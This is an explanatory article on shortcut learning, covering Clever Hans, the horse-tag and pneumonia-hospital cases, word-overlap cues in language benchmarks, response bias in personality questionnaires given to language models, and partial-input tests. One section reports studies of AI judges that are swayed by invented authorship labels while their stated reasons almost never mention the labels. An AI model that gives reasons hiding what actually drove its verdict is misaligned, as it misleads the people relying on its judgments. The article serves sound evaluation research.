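# Shortcut learning and spurious cues in questionnaire-based evaluations of AI models

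## What a shortcut is, and how a questionnaire becomes a model evaluation

Shortcut learning occurs when a system passes a test by using a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, instead of the ability the test was meant to measure. Researchers have documented it in image classifiers, medical software and language benchmarks. The same problem may affect questionnaires. Psychologists and AI researchers give language models questionnaires written for people, such as personality inventories and opinion polls, and treat the scores as evidence that the model is agreeable, leans left or avoids risk. Some of those scores may mainly reflect a habit of agreeing or a tendency to pick option A.

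The classic case of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten. Hans seemed to add, read, spell and recognise musical notes, and gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission that examined the act in September 1904 found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (published in English in 1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the experiments that explained it. He mainly used questions to which nobody present knew the answer. When he showed Hans numeral cards that no human could see, the horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 once the men knew the result.

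Pfungst then investigated how the information reached Hans. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. In about a third of earlier trials with smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had peered over the edge, and Hans was right in 72% of those trials. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that Hans did not need to see.

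Hans was watching the questioner's head. When people bent forward slightly to observe his hoof, he began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly gave a tiny upward jerk, and he stopped. Pfungst then gave these signals on purpose. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Asked for 3 plus 4, Hans tapped 14, because Pfungst did not move until then. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result. The blinders had removed the cue and shown that Hans needed it, and these trials showed that he followed it even when it conflicted with the right answer.

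### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and confounders

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning its working definition of a shortcut, a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. For a standard benchmark, people usually split a dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. Both parts come from the same distribution (the test set is called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"), so any accidental regularity in the training part also appears in the test part, and a model that relies on it scores well. Only a test that differs systematically from the training data, called an out-of-distribution test, can expose the shortcut.

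Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a small neural network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judge by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or use location. The network used location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance once location no longer predicted the answer. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the rule people intended. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended rule depends on the observer. They also require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution, which questionnaires have trouble providing.

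*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a later survey by Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A task maps input features $F_{\text{input}}$ to target features $F_{\text{target}}$, and people regard some of the input features, $F_{\text{relevant}}$, as the proper basis for the answer. A correlation between an input feature $f_i$ and a target $f_j$ is spurious when $f_i \notin F_{\text{relevant}}$, however strong it is. A spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. A spurious cue is the feature itself, such as the head jerk or the corner of the picture.

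Steinmann and colleagues trace spurious correlations to two origins, which they illustrate with the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds mostly appear against water because they live there, so that correlation exists in the world. If only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, the correlation would come from how someone collected the pictures. The researchers use "confounder" only in its causal sense, a common cause that makes two things correlate, although many machine-learning papers use the word loosely for the shortcut feature. For Hans, the confounder is the problem put to the questioner, which determines the correct number of taps and, through the questioner's expectation, the moment of the jerk.

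The set $F_{\text{relevant}}$ depends on the purpose of the test. If the task were to classify habitats, the water in the background would be relevant and the bird would be a distraction. Likewise, a tendency to say yes is relevant for a psychologist studying that tendency, but a spurious cue for one measuring agreeableness.

### Learned cues and unsafe scores

These definitions describe a model that learned something from data. The star-and-moon network was trained on examples in which location predicted the label, and it learned a rule about location. Researchers can diagnose the fault by examining the training data and the model, and repair it by changing either one.

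Developers don't normally train language models on agreeableness items with the right answers attached, but a questionnaire can still mislead. A spurious cue can explain the score equally well. For example, the model may agree with whatever statement is in the prompt, while the scoring key counts agreement as agreeableness. The weak point is then the inference from the score to the construct, the property that the questionnaire is meant to measure. A one-line program that always agrees could get the same score without having learned a shortcut. Researchers can address the problem by improving the questionnaire or making a more modest claim about what the score shows.

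The two problems can occur together, since a model may well have learned to agree during training, and its training data may also have included the questionnaire. A critic can challenge a score without knowing where the tendency to agree came from, by showing that a rule that ignores the content of the items would produce the same result. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a principle that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal behaviour in 1903. They recommend that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain its performance. This principle puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the system has the ability or trait, but it does not establish that the ability or trait is absent.

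### The parts of an item

An item is one question or statement together with its answer options. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg oversaw, has more than 3,000 items and more than 250 scales built from them. Anyone may copy or alter these without permission. The pool's *New IPIP 50 item scale* includes a sample questionnaire that asks people to describe themselves as they generally are, with statements such as "Am interested in people" and "Insult people". Each statement has a Likert scale beside it, which is a row of ordered options, here running from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". The options need labels, such as the numbers 1 to 5 or the letters A to E, so that a respondent can name the one they choose.

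The respondent does not see two further parts, the construct and the keying. The construct for both of these statements is agreeableness. "Am interested in people" is forward-keyed, so endorsing it raises the agreeableness score, while "Insult people" is reverse-keyed, so endorsing it lowers the score. The International Personality Item Pool's *Converting IPIP Item Responses to Scale Scores* gives forward-keyed items 1 point for "Very Inaccurate" up to 5 for "Very Accurate", and reverse-keyed items 5 down to 1. The scale score is the sum of these points, so ten items give a score between 10 and 50.

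Opinion polls have the same parts, though their options are often unordered categories. Evaluators also use yes/no items, some written by other models, about a model's inclinations. Choice tasks are keyed too. If the risky lottery is always option B, choosing B counts as appetite for risk, whatever led to the choice.

According to the Item Pool's guidance, item order and the number of options matter little to the results, and alternating the keying encourages people to pay attention to the content. This advice is about human respondents, and whether it holds for a language model is an empirical question.

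### Two ways to read an answer

A researcher turns a questionnaire into a model evaluation by putting each item into a prompt, recording the model's answer and applying the scoring key as if a person had replied. For example, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) treated each of 56 models as one respondent in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. In their main set-up, they presented every item in a fresh conversation and told the model to output exactly one of the valid answers.

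Reading the answer is less simple than it sounds. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One method uses these numbers directly. Santurkar and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), took the log probability $\ell_k$ of each option's letter as the next token and rescaled the results so that they sum to one:

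$$D(k) = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The result is a full distribution over the options from a single query. But the rescaling hides how likely the model was to answer with a letter. Suppose a model gives the letters A, B and C probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, and spreads the other 90% over words like "Sure" and "As". The formula returns 60%, 30% and 10%, which looks like a settled opinion, although the model had only a 10% chance of starting its reply with one of those letters.

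The alternative is to let the model write an answer and then work out which option it chose. This was hardly feasible with early models. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that evaluators could not interpret their text, so ranking the option probabilities was the sensible choice. Training models to follow instructions removed that reason and introduced preambles and refusals that the first token does not capture.

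In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's most probable option letter differs from its written answer. They put 414 public-opinion questions to six instruction-tuned models, shuffled the options ten times, and trained a classifier to sort the written replies. The two differed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, many of them refusals, and in as few as 13% for the largest. An example in the prompt could also distort the first-token result. When the template ended with "Answer: C", the first-token method assigned C to the large Llama 2 model about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

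Those models are now old, and the mismatch does not always occur. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), OLMo-7B answered each opinion question 100 times in free text. The distribution of its answers was very close to the one from log probabilities, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.034 (zero would mean identical distributions). Evaluators need to run this comparison for the model and prompt they are using.

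There are also intermediate methods. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight, which they group into reading token probabilities, restricting the model's output to valid options, and classifying open text afterwards. Across 32 million simulated answers to political surveys, the choice of method changed the results substantially, and restricted output did best overall. The models were predicting the answers of real respondents, so Ahnert and colleagues could judge the methods by comparing the predictions with the respondents' actual answers. Researchers have no such record to compare against when they use a questionnaire to learn what the model itself is like.

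### Why a missing answer key matters

An exam question has a correct answer, which helps evaluators detect many errors. Wang and colleagues also ran their comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The small Llama 2 model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by first tokens, so the first-token reading clearly underrated it. On the opinion items, they could establish only that the two readings differed. They also note that the worked examples evaluators often put before exam questions do not suit opinion questions, because no opinion is the correct one to demonstrate.

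The same gap hides response bias, a tendency to choose a certain position, label or end of the scale whatever the item says. A model that always picks A scores at chance on an exam with well-shuffled options, so the bias is easy to notice, but on a personality scale the same answers are scored as personality traits.

Suppose a questionnaire has ten agreeableness items, all forward-keyed, with five options from "disagree strongly" (1 point) to "agree strongly" (5 points). A program that prints "agree strongly" whatever it receives would score 50 out of 50, the highest trait score the scale allows. Its answers would also be perfectly uniform, so anyone who takes steady answers as the mark of a stable trait would credit the program with one.

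More respondents do not help. Take five such programs, each stuck on a different option. A program that earns 4 points on one item earns 4 on all of them, so every pair of items correlates perfectly across the five. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a scale's internal consistency, is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

for $k$ items with a mean correlation of $\bar{r}$. With $\bar{r} = 1$ it reaches its maximum of 1, and none of the programs has processed a single statement.

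Real models sometimes behave this way. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested returned the same number for every item of a 300-item personality inventory. Four were small, with roughly eight billion parameters or fewer, but the fifth had about 30 billion.

Reverse-keyed items let an evaluator separate a trait from a response bias. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), note that a bot that always agrees would score 5 on each forward-keyed item and 1 on each reverse-keyed one. A scale total does not show this difference. With this scoring, a program that always answers "Very Accurate" on the Item Pool's 50-item questionnaire would get the following profile.

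| Construct | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Score (10 to 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 4 | 34 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 | 4 | 34 |
| Emotional stability | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Intellect/imagination | 7 | 3 | 38 |

It is a count of the plus and minus signs in the scoring key, though it reads like a description of someone imaginative and rather anxious.

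## Documented shortcuts in vision, medicine and language

Spurious cues are harder to spot in real datasets than in an invented example. Specialists have overlooked them for years while the programs that relied on them scored well. Most of the best-documented cases date from 2018 to 2020 and concern image classifiers and early language models, so their figures are not estimates for current systems. The cases remain useful because the researchers knew the right answers and could check what happened when a suspected cue was no longer correlated with them.

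### Horses with a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC was a competition in which research groups trained programs to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs. The organisers collected the pictures automatically from the website Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, which neither the organisers nor the participants noticed for many years.

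Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used these photographs to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They measured average precision, which is higher the more consistently a classifier ranks pictures containing the object above those without it. Across all 20 categories, the neural network scored 72.12 out of 100 and the Fisher vector classifier scored 59.99. On horses the two were almost level, at 81.60 and 80.45.

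To find out what each classifier was using, they applied layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the classifier's output $f(\mathbf{x})$ among the pixels of the picture, so that the shares $R_p$ add up to the whole:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(\mathbf{x})$$

The shares form a heatmap when plotted over the picture. The neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest on the tag in the bottom left corner. Roughly a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

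Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer to "horse". Pfungst had tested Clever Hans in the same two steps, first hiding the cue and then making it conflict with the right answer.

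Edits to single photographs can't show how many of the 80.45 points depended on the tag. Four out of five horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have used something else for those. The researchers sorted the heatmaps into clusters and found four strategies. Two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A third relied on the horse and rider, and the fourth on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings, which, like the tag, are not part of the horse.

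The neural network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the developers had filled the borders of the others with extra pixels. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand, and found it only through the clustering.

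### Texture against shape

Texture is less clearly a spurious cue for recognising elephants than a copyright tag is for recognising horses, since elephants do have wrinkled grey skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared four networks with people to test whether image classifiers rely on an object's surface or its shape. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

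The researchers first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these images. But networks often fail on any picture that looks unlike their training data, so the unfamiliar style alone could have caused this. Any test that removes a cue has this problem, because the removal usually changes other things too.

The researchers therefore made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They had people and four networks classify each picture into one of 16 categories, and told the people that there was no right or wrong answer. Among the choices that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

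These percentages exclude the many choices, by both people and networks, that matched neither shape nor texture. They measure how often the remaining choices followed each cue when the two conflicted, so a network that prefers texture may still be able to use shape to some extent.

To test whether the training images were responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The outlines mostly survived, but the texture no longer indicated the object. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five guesses. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 92.9% on ordinary images but 16.4% on repainted ones. The same architecture trained on the repainted images scored 79.0% on them and 82.6% on ordinary ones. Its share of shape choices in the cat-and-elephant test also rose to 81%, so the architecture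 could learn shape, but ordinary ImageNet had not required it.

A further test supports this explanation. The researchers used a modified network that could process only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show most objects' outlines. It still reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% on the repainted version, even after training on that version.

Training the network only on repainted pictures removed the shortcut but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, counting only the top guess, from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both repainted and ordinary pictures, then further on the ordinary ones alone, brought accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original.

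### Recognising the hospital instead of the pneumonia

In medicine, the most informative case concerns chest radiographs. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 1.0% in a network of Indiana hospitals.

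Researchers trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using radiographs from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. They tested it on new radiographs from the same two places and on radiographs from Indiana, which were not used in training. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing yields an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking yields 1. The network reached 0.931 on the new radiographs from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

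The same network had an AUC of only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's radiographs alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, both well below its 0.931 on the combined test. The combined score can be higher because many of the pairs compared consist of a patient with pneumonia from Mount Sinai and a patient without it from the NIH. A model can rank these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule using only the hospital's pneumonia rate would score 0.861 on the combined test.

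The researchers trained a network to recognise which hospital a radiograph came from, and it identified more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH radiographs correctly. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH radiographs, most regions of the image were enough alone to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished radiographs from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so even a model for use at one hospital could have learned a shortcut.

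The researchers tested whether the pneumonia detector was relying on which hospital a patient came from. They built five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
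|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the hospital is useless as a cue and the two test scores agree. In the first row, 99% of the patients with pneumonia and about 47% of those without it come from Mount Sinai. Ranking by hospital alone would therefore give an AUC of

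$$\frac{1 + 0.99 - 0.47}{2} \approx 0.76$$

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the hospitals it was trained on, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana. The Indiana scores seem to fall, from 0.732 to 0.641, but this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana radiographs showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

### COVID-19 detectors

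Two years later, several research groups reported that they could detect COVID-19 from chest radiographs with high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive cases from one collection and all their negative cases from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this set-up with 408 positive images, largely from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as lettering or cropping, would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

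The resulting models did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. The researchers then trained models on the Spanish images, where both classes came from one region, and these also did poorly on outside data. Simpler models had the same problem. Models still did poorly on outside data when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This ruled out the explanation that the outside images came from infected people whose lungs looked normal.

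Heatmaps often highlighted the markers for left and right, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image (a factor of about 280 in the odds) and rose by 13.85 for the negative one (a factor of about a million). Because pasting anything into a radiograph might disturb a model, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. According to the reported p-values, none of these had as large an effect on the positive image, and about four did on the negative one. The numbers come from a single pair of images, so they don't indicate the average effect.

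DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing a model at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. In both the recreated dataset and the Spanish one, patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive images than in the negative ones, so a model could use shoulder position and still pass the outside test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the models' performance reflected real signs of the disease.

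Later work suggests that careful data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one possible cue, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the positive from the negative cases, a model trained on the dataset could use that cue as a shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these checks may still contain other cues. Collecting more images may not remove a shortcut, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, because the additional images can contain the same cue.

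### Word overlap in sentence pairs

Language researchers have found shortcuts in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding the passive, or by noticing that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

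*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to tell these apart. It targets three rules of thumb, under which a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, any unbroken stretch of it, or any complete clause inside it. These rules give the right answer on only half of the examples. The best model tested was BERT, a 2018 language model further trained on a standard inference dataset called MNLI. It scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test.

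| Rule the model might follow | Example in which the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

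The split between the cells shows that BERT was following a rule closely, even though its average accuracy over all six was about 55%, near the 50% that guessing would give in each. Ordinary people recruited online scored 75% where the answer was "implies" and 77% where it was not. They found the test hard too, but their mistakes didn't follow BERT's pattern.

Next, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% in all six cells, and its score on the ordinary test barely changed. The improvement partly carried over to a separate dataset of comparisons between animals and people. Accuracy on sentences that contradict the word rule rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

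Adding training examples to remove one shortcut could also create another. In one experiment, none of the passive sentences in the added examples implied the sentence they were paired with. BERT then misclassified every test example in which a passive sentence did imply its partner, probably because it had learned that passive sentences imply nothing. A high HANS score after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that a model understands sentence structure. BERT's score also doesn't show how a current model would perform, since the training data and the models have both changed so much.

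### An argument task and the word "not"

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements makes the reason support the claim. Logicians call this missing statement a warrant. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The argument works if other search engines don't redirect to Google, and fails if they all do.

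BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average of people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious, since the task seems to need knowledge about the world that BERT did not have. They looked for words that give the answer away. For a word $k$, let $\alpha_k$ be the number of questions in which it appears in exactly one of the two warrants, and $n$ the total number of questions. They defined two quantities:

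$$\text{coverage } \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}, \qquad \text{productivity } \pi_k = \frac{\text{cases where the warrant with } k \text{ is correct}}{\alpha_k}$$

The strongest single word was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. A program that picks the warrant with "not", and guesses when the word doesn't help, would get $0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.5$, or about 57%, far below BERT's 77%. In the test questions alone, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, so the rule would have been almost worthless there. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "cannot", and BERT seems to have combined them, so the familiar summary that it just looked for "not" is too simple. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without any claim or reason, its best run still reached 71%.

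Negating the claim in a question makes the other warrant the correct one. The researchers therefore added a copy of every question with its claim negated, so each pair of warrants appeared twice with opposite answers. Any rule based only on the warrants must get one of the two wrong. BERT's accuracy fell to 53% in its best run and 50% on average.

The experiment shows only that BERT's 77% score was not evidence that it understood arguments, so the score is useless for its original purpose. Niven and Kao drew the stronger conclusion that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments.

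### Why training favours such cues

If the background matches the bird in 95 of 100 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, a classifier that uses only the background gets 95% right. It would do about as well on new photographs from the same source, so testing it on those would not reveal that it ignores the bird. On photographs where each kind of bird appears equally often in front of water and land, it would get 50% right.

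Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. A common loss for one photograph is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that always says 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Suppose it learns to trust the background with 95% confidence. Then $p$ is 0.95 for 95 photographs and 0.05 for the other five, and the average loss is

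$$-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.20$$

The loss has dropped by 71%, although the model has learned nothing about birds. The formula contains only the probability of the correct label, so it doesn't penalise the model for using the background to reach that label. In the aviary, the same model's average loss would be 1.52, more than double the undecided model's, because it would be confidently wrong half the time.

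Learning the background also weakens the training signal for other cues. In a simple logistic model with one weight for the background and one for the bird's shape, each photograph pushes on the shape weight in proportion to the remaining error, $1 - p$. Suppose shape is the correct guide in all 100 photographs. Their combined push towards shape is $100 \times 0.5 = 50$ at the start, and $95 \times 0.05 + 5 \times 0.95 = 9.5$ after the model has learned the background. A cue that is easier to detect is learned earlier and so slows the learning of a harder one.

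With enough training, this simple model would still come to use shape, because the five exceptions keep shifting its weights in that direction. A large network can instead memorise the exceptions or pick up a second cue that covers them. McCoy and colleagues found that the MNLI training data contained 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could keep the overlap rule and add a second rule about negation to cover these cases.

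### Labels that sway a judge

Developers now often use language models as judges to compare two written answers and pick the better one. *The Judge Who Never Admits*, by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), tests whether a note about who wrote an answer changes the verdict. The six judges included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-235B. Each judged 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories.

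The researchers kept the two answers and their order the same and added a sentence about each. In one version, the first answer came with a note that a human had written it, and the second with a note that a language model had. In the other version they swapped the notes. The notes were invented, so they carried no information about the texts. The effect is the difference in how often the judge picked the first answer:

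$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first} \mid \text{human, model}) - P(\text{first} \mid \text{model, human})$$

A judge that ignored the notes would have a shift of zero. On the stories, Gemma 3 shifted 45 percentage points towards the answer with the human label, and GPT-4o shifted 16. On the explanations, GPT-4o shifted 6 points, a net change of only six verdicts out of 100. Marioriyad and colleagues describe their measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but their tables report the net shift, which can understate the number of flips because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

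Other labels had larger effects. Claude 3 Haiku favored stories labeled as written in 2025 over ones labeled as written in 1950 by 71 points, and Qwen3 favored stories by an "educated" author by 74. The gender labels had little effect, between about −6 and +4 points. On average, labels mattered more for the stories than for the explanations, which fits the idea that a judge relies on them more when there is no clear standard of quality.

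The judges also had to give a reason for each verdict. They mentioned the human or model label in at most 2% of their reasons, even where it had a strong effect. By contrast, Qwen3 mentioned labels for the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for verdicts on the explanations, but its shift was only −3 points. A judge's stated reasons were therefore a poor guide to whether a label had affected its verdict.

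All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment also can't show whether the preferences came from training data or from the way the prompt presented the notes. Either way, a false note can decide which answer wins, which is a problem for anyone relying on the verdicts.

### How the cues came to light

None of these shortcuts were apparent from ordinary test scores. Two very different horse classifiers scored about one point apart, and scores for pneumonia detection rose when the hospital became a better predictor of the disease. The researchers identified the cues the models used by breaking the link between cue and answer. Heatmaps and word counts helped them choose which cues to test. A shortcut could still go undetected if the new test set shared the cue with the old one, as with the shoulders in the COVID-19 images.

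Most of these experiments relied on a known right answer, but the judge experiment did not need one, because swapping two invented notes should leave the verdict unchanged whichever story was better. An evaluator can test a questionnaire item in the same way, by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the cue has influenced the score. An unchanged answer may still depend on another cue that the evaluator has not thought to change.

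## Tests that withhold part of the item

Researchers can also look for a cue with a partial-input test, which withholds the part of an item that should determine the answer. If a model still does well, something in the rest of the item must predict the answer. Niven and Kao ran one by training BERT on the warrants without the claim or the reason.

### Sentence pairs without the first sentence

The test became common in natural language inference, where the first sentence of a pair is the "premise" and the second the "hypothesis". Online workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 pairs. For each photo caption, which served as the premise, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A reader who sees only "The pets are sitting on a couch" can't tell which of the three it is without the caption.

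Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The classifier used only counts of words and word pairs, but it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. It scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets of MNLI, the dataset used to train McCoy and colleagues' BERT model, against a baseline of about 35%.

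The workers' writing habits explain much of this. To write a false sentence quickly, they often added a negation or put someone to sleep, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity. To write a true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal". Sentences that might be true tended to be longer, because workers added a detail or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues found the telltale words by computing the pointwise mutual information of each word $w$ and label $c$:

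$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

This measure is zero when the word and the label are independent, and positive when they occur together more often than by chance. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of a true sentence. Both ideas also appeared in the example given with the workers' instructions, which may have prompted the wording.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one dataset, generated from templates, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result of 80.6%. On another it scored 85.3% by giving every pair the most common label, so its scores need to be compared with that baseline.

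### Exams without the questions

An evaluator can run a partial-input test on a language model by deleting text from the prompt. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models (Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 worked examples in the same format. The questions came from ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag (common sense). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model significantly beat the majority baseline, the score for always choosing the most frequent answer letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

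People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given away many of the correct answers. When trained on the options alone, T5, an older and smaller model, reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed near the baseline on ARC. The larger models probably succeeded on ARC by using knowledge from their earlier training rather than word patterns in the benchmark.

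The models might also have memorised the test. To check, Balepur and colleagues restored the question and made the options useless by printing the correct answer four times, leaving all four options blank, or omitting them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. However, these prompts would not detect a model that remembered the text of an answer but not its letter.

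Another explanation is that the models worked out the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. When the options were a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core, Mixtral asked which was most likely to be biodegradable. The original question was which would decay fastest. For Llama 2 on ARC, the researchers examined 43 cases in which the invented question had an answer among the options and the model chose the correct option. In 42% of them, the invented question had the same meaning as the original.

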